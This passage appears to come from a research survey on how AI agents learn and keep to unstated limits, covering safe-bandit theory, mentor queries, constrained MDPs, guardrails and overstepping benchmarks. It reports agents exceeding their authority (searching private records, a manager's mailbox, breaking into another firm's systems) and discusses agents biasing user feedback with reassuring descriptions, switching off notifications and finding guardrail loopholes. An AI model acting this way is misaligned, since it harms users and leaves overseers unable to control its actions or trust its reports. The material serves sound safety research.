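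If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also be reasonably spread out. Otherwise, the tenant could face a new hour each day that fell in the gap where the cut-off might be. This condition is unnecessary if the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, is also finite.

The algorithm keeps a list of candidate policies, each with a weight, and works roughly as follows:

1. In a randomly chosen share of rounds, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every candidate that would have answered differently.
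2. In the other rounds, it draws a candidate policy, favouring those with more weight, and looks up what that policy would do.
3. If it has no record of the mentor choosing that action in a similar situation, it asks.
4. Otherwise it takes the action.

The random questions keep the number of mistakes low. Because the agent also asks about unfamiliar situations, each mistake adds little risk. With one feature, a million rounds and constants of 1, the agent asks in about one round in ten and makes about 100 mistakes. Each mistake adds a risk of about 0.01 per cent, for a total of about 1 per cent.

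The next table uses the same simplification and also leaves out logarithms. Extra risk is the mentor's chance of getting through the whole run minus the agent's.

| Rounds | Extra risk, 1 feature | Rounds with a question, 1 feature | Extra risk, 10 features | Rounds with a question, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 32% | 72% | 85% |
| 1 million | 1% | 10% | 52% | 72% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 3.2% | 37% | 61% |

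The situations an office assistant faces have far more than ten features. The theorem shows that an agent can safely become independent, but the guarantee has little practical use unless a few features capture what matters.

Local generalisation is also a strong assumption for norms. Plaut and colleagues allow any set of features that makes the assumption true, and their algorithm doesn't need to know $L$. But it does need distances between situations, and they suggest that a detector of unfamiliar inputs could supply them. The detector would have to place a letter to a patient far from the same letter to the patient's employer.

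They also prove that the agent needs some assumption of this kind. Without one, a single wrong action could be fatal no matter how familiar the situation looked, and no algorithm can avoid every mistake while asking only rarely.

### The mentor's mistakes

The theorem compares the agent with the mentor, so the agent inherits the mentor's errors. If the mentor's own choices carry a 0.1 per cent risk in each round, an agent with no regret still has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 rounds safely. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid those without one.

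When learning norms, an agent may also ask the wrong person. A user can say which changes to their own documents they would mind, but if they say it is fine to read a colleague's messages, the colleague may still object. If the colleague does object, an agent that copied the user perfectly would have no regret but would break the norm every time it read those messages.

A safe mentor doesn't have to be good at the task. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn reward, and still measures them against the mentor. But it describes a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent can do better than the mentor. If the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes happens to take the best one, the agent can eventually earn as much as the best policy would. Kosoy's result requires finite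 numbers of situations and hypotheses about the world.

### An agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses a different rule for when to ask. The agent has a list of possible world models, each with a weight, much like the list of theories in the Bayesian harm bounds. It selects models from the highest weight down until together they hold more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total weight, then judges each plan by the worst result any of them predicts. A higher $\beta$ makes the agent more pessimistic.

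To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The mentor chooses the action if the result exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's best plan by more than a random positive amount, or if that worst-case value is zero.

Suppose the assistant gives its three theories about a third unrequested change weights of 90 per cent (gentle objection), 9 per cent (a dislike of changes to dates) and 1 per cent (taking over). The third change is worth 0.9, 0.6 or 0.1 under these theories, respectively, and stopping at two is worth 0.7 under all of them. With $\beta = 0.8$, the assistant considers only the gentle-objection theory and makes the change. With $\beta = 0.95$, it also considers the theory about dates, under which the change is worth less than stopping,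 so it stops at two.

The more pessimistic assistant will sometimes let the user decide. Suppose it is sure that the user would make the third change, and the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The assistant draws the gentle theory 90 per cent of the time, and the user's choice then looks better by 0.2. It defers if the random amount is below 0.2, which happens a tenth of the time, so it defers in about 9 per cent of such decisions overall.

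Cohen and Hutter prove that if the true world is on the list, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and its chance of deferring falls to zero. They don't show how quickly either happens.

Under their safety theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause an event that has never happened, even if nobody has told it that the event is bad. The proof uses a copy of the true world in which all reward stops forever once the event occurs. Until then the two worlds look identical, so no data can lower the copy's weight relative to the original. If $\beta$ is high enough to include the copy, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers.

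The chance that this protection ever fails is at most

$$\frac{1 - \beta}{w_E}$$

where $w_E$ is the copy's weight at the start. If that weight is 1 in 1,000 and the designers accept a 1 per cent chance of failure, $\beta$ has to be 0.99999.

This is attractive for unstated norms because nobody has to describe the forbidden act. If no one has ever forwarded a patient's record, the agent probably won't either. But once the mentor has forwarded one to a specialist, forwarding records is no longer unprecedented. The theorem can still cover the narrower event of forwarding one to an employer, though events that are more complicated to describe generally require a higher $\beta$.

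The agent avoids harmless novelties just as it avoids dangerous ones. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), Cohen says it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, takes this to mean that a safe version might always defer. The agent is also an idealisation, since its calculations are infeasible for all but very simple lists of models.

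### When there is nobody to ask

Liaw and Plaut (2025) remove the mentor in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In each round, their agent either commits to following an existing policy or abstains, which always earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works in familiar situations, and its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from them.

One theorem shows that an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. Another shows that caution has limits. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret approaches zero, because testing the policy might cause an unacceptably large loss and never testing it might mean giving up a reward in every round.

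The algorithm therefore abstains outside a trusted region around familiar situations. It divides this region into small cells and commits in each one until the results show that committing there does harm. So it still learns by trial and error, but only where the damage is limited.

The limit is fairly loose. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, which is about 7 for 1,000 rounds and 14 for a million. If $L$ is 1, a single mistake in a million-round run can cause a loss nearly 14 times the largest possible gain. An agent therefore takes bigger risks in a longer run. That makes sense if it can make up for a loss later, but a person whose secret it reveals doesn't benefit from its later successes. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any single error in their model can be made up for in a long enough run.

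Abstaining also has to be harmless in every situation, which it isn't for an agent that answers an emergency line.

### Asking before choosing

Sometimes an agent can ask all its questions before it takes any action that has consequences. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that knows the reward of each option but not whether people will accept it. In one example, a manufacturer wants to make the lowest-calorie cookie that at least 95 per cent of customers like. It can easily count the calories, but it needs expensive trials to find out what customers like.

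Each option $x$ has a known reward $\theta^\top x$ and is acceptable if $\phi^\top x \le 0$, but the learner doesn't know $\phi$. Each question returns a noisy reading of $\phi^\top x$ for one option. The learner tries to find the acceptable option with the highest reward using as few questions as possible.

Their algorithm, Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), asks only where the answer could change the final choice. Suppose an assistant is considering four ways to improve a report, and the user's objection must not exceed 1:

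| Option | Reward | Plausible objection | Does the assistant need to ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite everything | 9 | 1.2 to 1.6 | No, it is unacceptable |
| Reorder the sections | 7 | 0.7 to 1.3 | Yes |
| Correct the dates | 5 | 0.4 to 0.8 | No, it is acceptable |
| Change the fonts | 3 | 0.8 to 1.4 | No, correcting the dates is better |

ACOL chooses questions that reduce the greatest remaining uncertainty about such undecided options. When no undecided options are left, it recommends the best option known to be acceptable.

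Lindner and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Leaving out a factor for the failure probability, any learner needs a number of questions of at least the order of

$$H = \min_\lambda \max_{x} \frac{\|x\|^2_{A_\lambda^{-1}}}{(\phi^\top x)^2}$$

Here $\lambda$ is how the learner divides its questions among the options. The top of the fraction is the uncertainty about $x$ that this division leaves, and the bottom is the square of the option's distance from the limit. The maximum covers every option with at least as much reward as the right answer, because the learner has to establish that the options with more reward are unacceptable. $H$ is never more than $d/C^2$, where $d$ is the number of features and $C$ is the distance from the limit to the closest option. With ten features and a distance of 0.1, $H$ is at most 1,000. ACOL matches the lower bound in the worst case, apart from logarithmic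 factors.

In one experiment, adding features irrelevant to the decision increased the number of questions needed by methods that spread their questions evenly, but not by ACOL. Another experiment compared a simpler variant of ACOL with a learner that, like Safe-LUCB, chose only options it had already established were acceptable. This cautious learner needed far more questions than the ACOL variant on a problem where it could move along a line of options, and it got stuck on the other problems.

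They also tested the method on a simulated car, with rewards for reaching a goal and a constraint for rules such as keeping away from other vehicles. When they turned the constraint into a penalty on the reward, they had to adjust the penalty for each new scenario. With three vehicles blocking the road, the car with the penalty tried to squeeze through, while the car with the constraint stopped. ACOL needed about 100,000 yes-or-no answers, supplied by a formula rather than by people, to find the right way of driving. A version with narrower confidence intervals needed about 1,000 and still found it in the tests, but it isn't guaranteed to do so.

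The learner may try out dangerous ways of driving to get feedback on them, which is acceptable only because the car is in a simulator. An office assistant could similarly show the user a preview of the reordered report. Other acts can't be previewed well. The manufacturer has to bake the cookies to get feedback on them, and users may not know how they feel about an assistant writing to their friends until it has done so.

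### Do current agents ask?

*τ-Rec-Books* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, 2026) tested whether agents find out what a user wants before recommending one book from a catalogue of 20,000. The researchers kept each request the same and varied only when a simulated user revealed its requirements, such as the language or the period. The averages below cover four language models and two search tools, on tasks for which the catalogue contained a suitable book.

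| The user's requirements | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All stated at the start | 0.975 |
| One stated, the rest revealed on request | 0.756 |
| At least one never stated | 0.283 |

The agents were able to ask about unstated requirements, but mostly needed to be told to. In the middle condition, they often didn't ask, even though a single question naming every field would have revealed everything. GPT-6.1 Sol, the only frontier model in the test, found out none of the remaining requirements in 40 to 49 per cent of trials. It succeeded in all 101 trials in which it found out everything. When the instructions told the agents to ask about unstated requirements, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate rose by 59 percentage points, and every agent succeeded in at least 93.1 per cent of trials.

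Real people leave many of their requirements unsaid at first. Narasimhan and Narasimhan examined 11,348 conversations in which people recommended films to each other. Users volunteered 36 per cent of their first requirements about genre, era or origin, gave 52 per cent in answer to a question, and mentioned 12 per cent only after hearing a suggestion.

The agent's success rate was lowest when the user would not state a requirement. If the agent asked about the right field, the user declined to say more, which revealed that a requirement existed but not what it was. The agent could still propose books, and the user would accept or reject them without giving reasons. Proposing books this way is ideal for an agent learning a limit, because it can find out what is unacceptable without doing it.

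The agents made little use of proposals. In 78 per cent of their failures, they recommended a book they had never proposed. A simple script that proposed popular books until the user accepted one solved 28 of 45 tasks, and a script that also used each rejection to rule out possible requirements solved 43. When the researchers told the agents to propose first, their success rates rose to between 0.483 and 0.617. Explaining to the agents what a refusal to answer and a rejection meant raised the rates to between 0.708 and 0.825. Their remaining weakness was working out systematically what the rejections implied.

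The test covered only books, and the agent faced no penalty for asking questions. The researchers did not check their simulated user against real people. When language models played the user instead, one agent's success rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, partly because these users revealed everything they were supposed to in only about half the trials.

### Requests that nobody reads

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command, but people may not read the request. Of the 16 people in a user study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 said they read such requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" to get rid of them. That sample is small, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval,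 sometimes because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

These figures undermine the assumption in Plaut and colleagues' theorem that the mentor's policy is fixed. A person who answers the first ten requests thoughtfully may approve the next two hundred without reading them, so asking more often can make each answer worse. Suppose someone reads one request in five and stops every harmful one they read. If the agent makes five harmful requests, the chance that the person stops all five is about 1 in 3,000. Measuring regret would not reveal the problem, because an agent that does as well as an inattentive mentor has zero regret.

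Inattentive approval, like silence, is weak evidence about what people want. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving.

The mentor in these theorems also has an easier job than someone who approves requests, because he only has to say what he would do. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if he would never have carried it out himself. For serious matters, then, asking "What would you do here?" is safer than asking "May I do this?", although the first takes more effort to answer.

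An agent can make fewer requests if each answer covers more cases. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* offers limited-scope permissions, which people chose 46.3 per cent of the time, 3.5 times as often as with ordinary requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) examines standing rules that users write in plain language about consequences such as spending money, sending messages or deleting files. A rule about consequences is easier to judge than a command, but it may not fit a situation its author did not foresee.

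The agent also has to understand how far a refusal extends. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, and when the agent carried on by another route, the practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the boundary. Finding another route was helpful if the practitioner objected only to one command, but off limits if the objection was to what the agent was trying to achieve. The agent needed to ask which was meant.

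## What does the bandit model leave out of open-ended work?

In a safe bandit, today's action does not change what is possible or permitted tomorrow. If the tenant plays her trumpet too long on Monday, she still has the same trumpet, neighbours and limit on Tuesday. An agent doing open-ended work changes its own circumstances as it goes, for example by deleting files, making promises or passing on information that nobody can take back.

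Giving the learner a richer model of the world can fix several of these omissions, at least in theory, but it does not address the possibility that an agent knows a limit and crosses it anyway. A safe bandit stays within the set of actions certified as safe because a program computes that set and chooses only from it. An agent built on a language model has no such program unless someone adds one.

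### Actions that change what comes next

Suppose an AI assistant has to free up space on a team's shared drive. Deleting old photographs is fine if a backup exists but a serious mistake otherwise. A bandit model could include whether a backup exists in the context. But the assistant can also create or destroy backups, and a bandit model cannot represent actions that change the next context.

The usual model for this is a constrained Markov decision process. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, divide the run into episodes of $H$ steps. At each step the agent is in some state $s$ and takes an action $a$. It earns a reward $r(s,a)$, incurs a cost $c(s,a)$ and moves to a new state with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. At the start it knows none of these three functions. A policy is safe if its expected total cost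 in an episode stays within a limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c(s_h, a_h)\right] \le \tau$$

A bandit is the special case with one state and one step per episode.

According to *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), an agent cannot explore an unknown process of this kind without violations unless further assumptions are made. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) assumes that the agent already knows where each action leads and must learn only the rewards and costs. Under that assumption, its algorithm keeps to the constraints throughout learning, with high probability. For the shared drive, the agent would need to know beforehand which deletions could be reversed.

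Liu and colleagues drop that assumption and rely on a known safe default. It is a policy whose expected cost $c^0$ is below the limit, and their algorithm uses it as follows:

1. At first it follows the default in every episode. Throughout the run, it records where each action leads and what it costs.
2. It adds a safety margin to each estimated cost:

$$\hat c(s,a) + (1 + H|S|)\sqrt{\frac{Z}{N(s,a)}}$$

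3. Once this cautious estimate puts the default's own cost less than halfway from $c^0$ to $\tau$, it considers every policy whose cautious cost is within the limit.
4. Among these, it follows the policy with the highest optimistic reward.

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, $N(s,a)$ is how many times the agent has tried the action in that state at that step, and $Z$ grows slowly with the length of the run. The margin is wide because it also covers uncertainty about where the action leads. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no policy the agent follows exceeds the limit, and regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes.

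The agent may have to wait impractically long before it can explore. Suppose there are 100 states and five actions, each episode has ten steps, the default's expected cost is 1 below the limit, and δ is 0.01. Even if the default always passes through the same ten states, the agent must repeat it for about 18 billion episodes before step 3 lets it try anything else. The constants in such proofs are usually loose, and an engineer could shrink the margin, but the theorem would then no longer apply.

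If the agent knows only that some safe policy exists and what its cost is, a different algorithm by Liu and colleagues keeps the total excess cost below a fixed amount, however long the run. In this total, an episode below the limit can offset one above it. The method in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* does not allow such offsetting, but it guarantees only that the share of episodes exceeding the limit by more than a chosen amount will shrink towards zero.

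Plaut and colleagues point out that results of this kind, in which the agent has no help, assume a known safe policy, observed costs and regular resets. The resets matter most for irreversible acts, because each episode starts afresh with the deleted photographs restored. A recycle bin that keeps files for 30 days gives the assistant something similar, but there is no equivalent for a message that a client has read.

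### Without a fresh start

In later work, Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem called Heaven or Hell. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know which is which. If it tries one to find out, it may be stuck with low reward. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

Some researchers avoid the problem by judging an agent only on what it does in the situations it has reached. By that standard an agent in Hell is doing fine, because no action there is better than any other. Plaut and colleagues instead run the mentor and the agent separately from the same start and compare their rewards. This regret has two parts:

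$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t^m, \pi^m(s_t^m)) - \sum_t r(s_t, \pi^m(s_t))\right]}_{\text{worse situations}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t, \pi^m(s_t)) - \sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\right]}_{\text{worse actions}}$$

Here $s_t^m$ is the mentor's state at step $t$, $s_t$ is the agent's, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. Suppose the assistant deletes the only copy of a folder on day 10 of 100, and from then on does exactly what the user would do with the remaining files. A day's work is worth 1 with the folder and 0.2 without it. Although the assistant's actions after day 10 are no worse than the user's would be, it is in a worse situation and loses 0.8 a day for 90 days, so its regret is 72.

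Under their theorem, an agent that avoids irreparable mistakes almost as well as the mentor also earns almost as much reward. If its extra irreparable harm over a run of $T$ steps is at most $R$, its total regret is at most $(T+1)R$. With $R = 0.01$ and 1,000 steps, its regret is at most about 10 out of a possible 1,000. The agent needs no resets or known safe default because it asks the mentor in unfamiliar situations.

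Plaut and colleagues' guarantee still depends on the assumptions behind their earlier theorem, such as a fixed mentor. The agent must also see the whole state, but the assistant can't see whether someone has a second copy on a laptop at home. The bound is weak when situations have many features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on average regret after a million steps is about 3 per cent of the maximum with one feature and 53 per cent with ten. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

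### Permitted steps that add up

Suppose the assistant answers a client's questions about a colleague's availability. It says in one email that she is away on Thursday, in another that she will be in Leeds, and in a third that she has asked for a copy of her contract. Each remark may be acceptable by itself, but together they suggest to a client who knows the industry that she is about to join a rival firm in Leeds. A constraint applied to each action separately would allow all three emails.

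The constrained process of Liu and colleagues partly solves this problem because it limits the total cost of an episode. If each personal detail costs 0.3 and the limit is 1, the assistant can reveal three details but not four.

This works when costs add up, as they roughly do for the reminders someone receives in a day. It works less well for the three emails, because three connected facts can reveal more than ten unrelated ones. The model can represent this if the state records what the client has already been told. But 20 facts that the client may or may not know produce more than a million possible states, and the safety margin grows in proportion to the number of states.

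The limit also applies only to the *expected* total cost. An assistant that revealed nothing in nine episodes out of ten and had a total cost of 10 in the other would meet a limit of 1.

The designer also has to decide when an episode ends. Ten reminders a day may be within the limit while 300 a month amount to harassment. The designer can make the episode a month long, but then the agent has fewer episodes to learn from and needs a wider safety margin. If five companies' agents each send the same person two reminders a day, that person also gets about 300 a month, though every agent stays within its own limit. No single agent has the combined count needed to detect this.

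### Actions that nobody listed

A simple bandit algorithm chooses from a list of actions or amounts that its designer drew up. An agent that can write and run commands has no such list, and a new action may look ordinary when measured by the features the designer chose. For example, the assistant's constraint is based on the number of unrequested changes. If the assistant replaces "shall" with "will" throughout a contract in one command, that may count as one change even though it alters 300 clauses.

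An agent can also reach a forbidden result through permitted actions. Suppose a user tells the assistant not to email a draft to the client, and the assistant saves it in a folder that the client can open. The client then has the draft even though the assistant sent no email. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) recounts a July 2026 test in which OpenAI agents without direct internet access used a permitted tool to communicate with one another and eventually broke into another company's systems.

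One reply is to limit outcomes instead of actions. The guardrail Bengio and colleagues propose estimates the probability that a proposed action will lead to harm, so nobody has to list the forbidden actions. For the draft, harm would mean that the client sees it, whether by email, through a shared folder or in some way nobody has thought of.

The difficulty is then in the prediction. At least one theory on the guardrail's list has to predict correctly what happens when an agent puts a file in that folder, and someone has to supply data about what counts as harm. Another open problem, according to Bengio and colleagues, is how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

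A small error rate gives little protection against an agent that searches for such loopholes. Suppose the estimate wrongly passes one dangerous plan in 10,000, and an agent considers 50,000 dangerous plans. On average, five will pass. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is over 99 per cent. If dangerous plans also tend to earn more reward, the agent will probably choose one that passed. Testing the guardrail on randomly chosen plans would therefore greatly overstate its safety.

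### Limits that move

The assistant learned over many sessions that its user's objection was 0.2 per change. People change their minds, though, and offices get new managers. A simple remedy is to forget old data. If the assistant uses only its last $W$ sessions and always works at its certified limit, that limit settles at

$$5 - \frac{5}{\sqrt{W}}$$

The assistant makes 4.5 changes with a memory of 100 sessions and 4 with a memory of 25. It therefore has to permanently give up some useful changes to keep its information recent.

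Suppose the user becomes more sensitive overnight, and the objection rises to 0.25 per change, so that the user will accept at most four changes. An assistant with a memory of 100 sessions would exceed the limit immediately and continue to do so for more than 50 sessions, until enough old readings had dropped out of its memory. An assistant with a memory of 25 sessions would already be making four changes, which the user would only just accept.

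No memory length restores the per-round guarantee after a sudden change, because on the first day the assistant has no data about the new limit. The guarantee returns if the designer knows how fast the limit can move. If the objection per change can rise by at most 0.0002 per session, the assistant can raise its estimate from each reading by that amount for every session since that reading. This may suit a slow drift in office customs, but not a new manager or law. Neely and Yu's method for constraints that change over time limits the total violation but does not prevent violations.

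When an agent works for people with different norms, it can treat each group's norm as a separate constraint and do only what satisfies all of them. But there may be no such action. Suppose an employer requires a manager to receive a copy of every email to clients, while a client insists that only the sender see the correspondence. Any reply to the client breaks one of these rules, and not replying may break a third. The theorem of Liu and colleagues does not apply here because it assumes that a safe policy exists. Someone has to decide which norm takes priority, because more data about people's reactions will not settle the question.

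Serious norms may conflict less than this example suggests. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, compared how AI agents overstepped their authority with laws in the European Union, mainland China, Singapore and Hong Kong. Of the runs they could link to any provision, 93.5 per cent matched provisions in at least two of these places, most often rules against collecting more personal data than necessary. A match does not prove that any law was broken, and unwritten customs probably vary more than data protection law does.

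The agent's own actions can also move a limit. Suppose the user gets used to the assistant, so that each session at the limit raises the number of changes they accept by 1 per cent. After 70 sessions they accept about twice as many as at the start, though the assistant has never exceeded the limit. The user's trust may have grown in the ordinary way, or they may have lost control of the document so gradually that they never objected.

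A constrained Markov decision process can represent changes in the user's tolerance by making that tolerance part of the state. But an agent that plans ahead in such a model has an incentive to raise the user's tolerance, because a more tolerant user lets it earn more reward. The constraint does not prevent this unless someone has decided which ways of changing a user's attitude are acceptable.

### Influence over the evidence

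The assistant can also change the objection the user reports without changing the user's actual objection. Suppose the user would object at 0.2 per change if they saw the edits. The assistant starts to describe the edits as "minor formatting", and the user reports 0.1 based on that description. The assistant's certified limit then rises towards ten changes, at which the user's actual objection would be 2, twice the allowed level. This can happen without any intention to deceive, if the assistant uses descriptions that were followed by low reported objections in the past.

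The safety proofs for bandits assume that errors in the readings average out to zero whatever the learner does, which excludes cases where the learner's actions bias the readings. Bengio and colleagues address such cases more directly by modeling an agent that can try to reach a state where harm has occurred but the record shows none. They consider one theory about harm and another about recorded harm, which make the same predictions only while the record is accurate.

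After the record fails, the data favour the wrong theory. Suppose both theories start with a weight of one half, and the assistant has switched off the notifications that tell the user about deleted files. It then deletes a file the user needed, and no complaint arrives. If this silence has a probability of 10 per cent under the theory about harm and 90 per cent under the theory about recorded harm, the weight of the first theory falls to 10 per cent. After three such deletions it is about 0.14 per cent. If the cautious guardrail used its earlier minimum weight of 0.0049 (0.49 per cent), it would drop the correct theory and treat unnoticed deletions as harmless.

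That is why the agent must avoid the *first* act of interference, while a guardrail with a low enough minimum weight very probably still has both theories in its cautious set.

This reply assumes that the correct theory is on the list and that it correctly identifies interference. Switching off notifications is clearly interference, but a reassuring description of an edit is a much less clear case, because the assistant has to describe its edits somehow. The reply also assumes that the record is reliable at the start, which is doubtful if the user was already too polite to complain.

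Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that the simulated user's wishes never change in their tests, whereas a real person may change their preferences, negotiate over what the agent may do, or answer differently depending on how the agent frames its request.

### Knowing a limit and keeping to it

An agent could learn and represent a limit perfectly and still break it. A language model that reads "do not open the manager's mailbox" produces an action based on that sentence, the task, the files and its training. Nothing in this process removes forbidden actions from consideration.

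When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the hidden norm in NormGym, it still failed about one test in ten, though some of those failures may have been mistakes in carrying out the task. Simulated cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute give more direct evidence that a model can break a norm it knows. In these tests, which ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

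Cao and colleagues built the Authorization Drift Benchmark to test whether agents stay within their authority when they could do the job without exceeding it. It contains 648 simulated tasks in seven areas, such as finance, security and office work. Each task can be completed by a permitted route that takes some effort, but there are also several tempting shortcuts that are forbidden. In one task, the agent has to draft a follow-up email and already has the contact record it needs. An agent that oversteps also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. Nobody tells it to do this, but details in the results of its permitted steps make the unauthorised step seem natural.

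The researchers tested 13 models. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Tasks completed | Runs that overstepped | Completed without overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

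The models that completed the most tasks also overstepped most often. Llama-4-Maverick rarely overstepped, but it finished little of its work. The largest Qwen model overstepped less than the four smaller ones, so size alone does not explain the pattern.

Overstepping seems to have helped the models little. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed within its authority, it completed 92.8 per cent of tasks, almost the same as its overall rate. For 86.18 per cent of the tasks, at least one of eight models succeeded without overstepping in at least one run. Overstepping was also mostly consistent across attempts rather than a matter of chance. In tasks where one of the three models that overstepped most did so at least once in four attempts, it overstepped in 83 to 86 per cent of attempts on average.

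Collecting too much data was the most common problem, and it usually happened early in a task. Going beyond the requested job, or carrying on after it was done, tended to come later. Having the agent make a plan and then carry it out reduced overstepping for three of the four models Cao and colleagues tested this way, in one case from 61 to 8 per cent. But that model's completion rate in runs without overstepping fell from 94 to 23 per cent.

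These rates do not show how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because the researchers kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B produced half of those trial runs, which may partly explain its high rate. A person checked 20 of the finished tasks and judged the permitted route feasible in only 70 per cent. The benchmark also counts only single actions on its list of violations, so it misses permitted steps that together overstep and routes its designers did not foresee.

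Most importantly for the comparison with safe bandits, the overall rates do not separate agents that don't know a limit from agents that know it and ignore it. Some of the limits are explicit prohibitions, while others cover actions that a reasonable professional would check before taking. An agent that opens the manager's mailbox may think this is normal in an office. Better learning would help an agent with that misunderstanding, but not one that recognises the limit and goes ahead.

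### Overstepping without doing harm

Zhang and colleagues developed 286 tasks from 44 reported cases in which a real agent had exceeded its instructions. For each task, they wrote down the instruction, what counts as completing it, and which actions exceed it. In their opening example, a user asks which emails she could archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some of them itself. She loses nothing important, so the run would pass a test that checks only for damage.

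The experiment covered GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each with low and high reasoning effort and in three different software frameworks. The agents could technically take unauthorised actions, and they could also ask a simulated user, who refused any proposal that went too far. Agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for the best combination of model, effort and framework to 26.6 per cent for the worst.

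| Comparison | Runs that overstepped |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| With or without direct harm | 17.9% or 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions or ordinary pressure | 17.6% or 23.5% |
| Asked the user before finishing, or did not | 14.0% or 21.6% |

The differences by reasoning effort and by harm are not statistically significant. If agents overstepped mainly because they had not thought enough about the limits, more reasoning should have made them overstep less. The lack of a significant effect is only weak evidence about what they knew, because an agent can reason for a long time without considering what its user has authorised.

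Agents did worse under ordinary pressures than when someone had planted malicious instructions. Developers may have trained them to recognise attacks and obvious dangers more than to respect the boundaries of a job. If that is so, it would matter for norms like the Awá rule about feathers, which people uphold even though breaking it does no material damage.

Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped less often, even after Zhang and colleagues controlled for model, framework, effort and subject area. This does not prove that asking reduced overstepping, because agents may ask more in tasks where the limits are easier to notice. Agents asked in 31.8 per cent of runs overall, ranging from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 45.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.

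A person checked 100 runs and agreed with the automatic verdict on overstepping in 97 of them. Each task had a five-minute limit, so the 19.2 per cent figure is weak evidence about work that lasts for days. Zhang and colleagues, like Cao and colleagues, count only the violations they had listed in advance.

Developers face the same problem with their newest models. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in these tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had become less likely to stop before a task was complete, and that OpenAI had difficulty balancing this persistence with staying in scope.

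### A limit outside the agent

Better training may make overstepping rarer, but a lower rate in tests doesn't guarantee that the model won't overstep in any given round. That guarantee requires something other than the model to check each action before it takes effect. *Subjects, Not Authors* uses the term "execution boundary" for the point where a model's decision becomes an event in the world, and describes it as the only place where enforcement is possible.

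A designer could put a safe bandit's certified set at this boundary. The agent would propose an action, and a separate program would allow it only if it was in the set. Safe-LUCB's safety proof does not depend on how the learner chooses within the certified set, so it would not matter whether the agent understood the limit or wanted to respect it.

The program would need to monitor every action that has consequences, and the agent must not be able to change the program or its data. The program would also have to describe each action by the features that matter. Otherwise, it would allow the agent to leave a draft in a shared folder, where other people can read it, because no email was sent. It can reliably stop an agent from opening a particular mailbox or deleting files that have no backup, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a letter of condolence is too cheerful.
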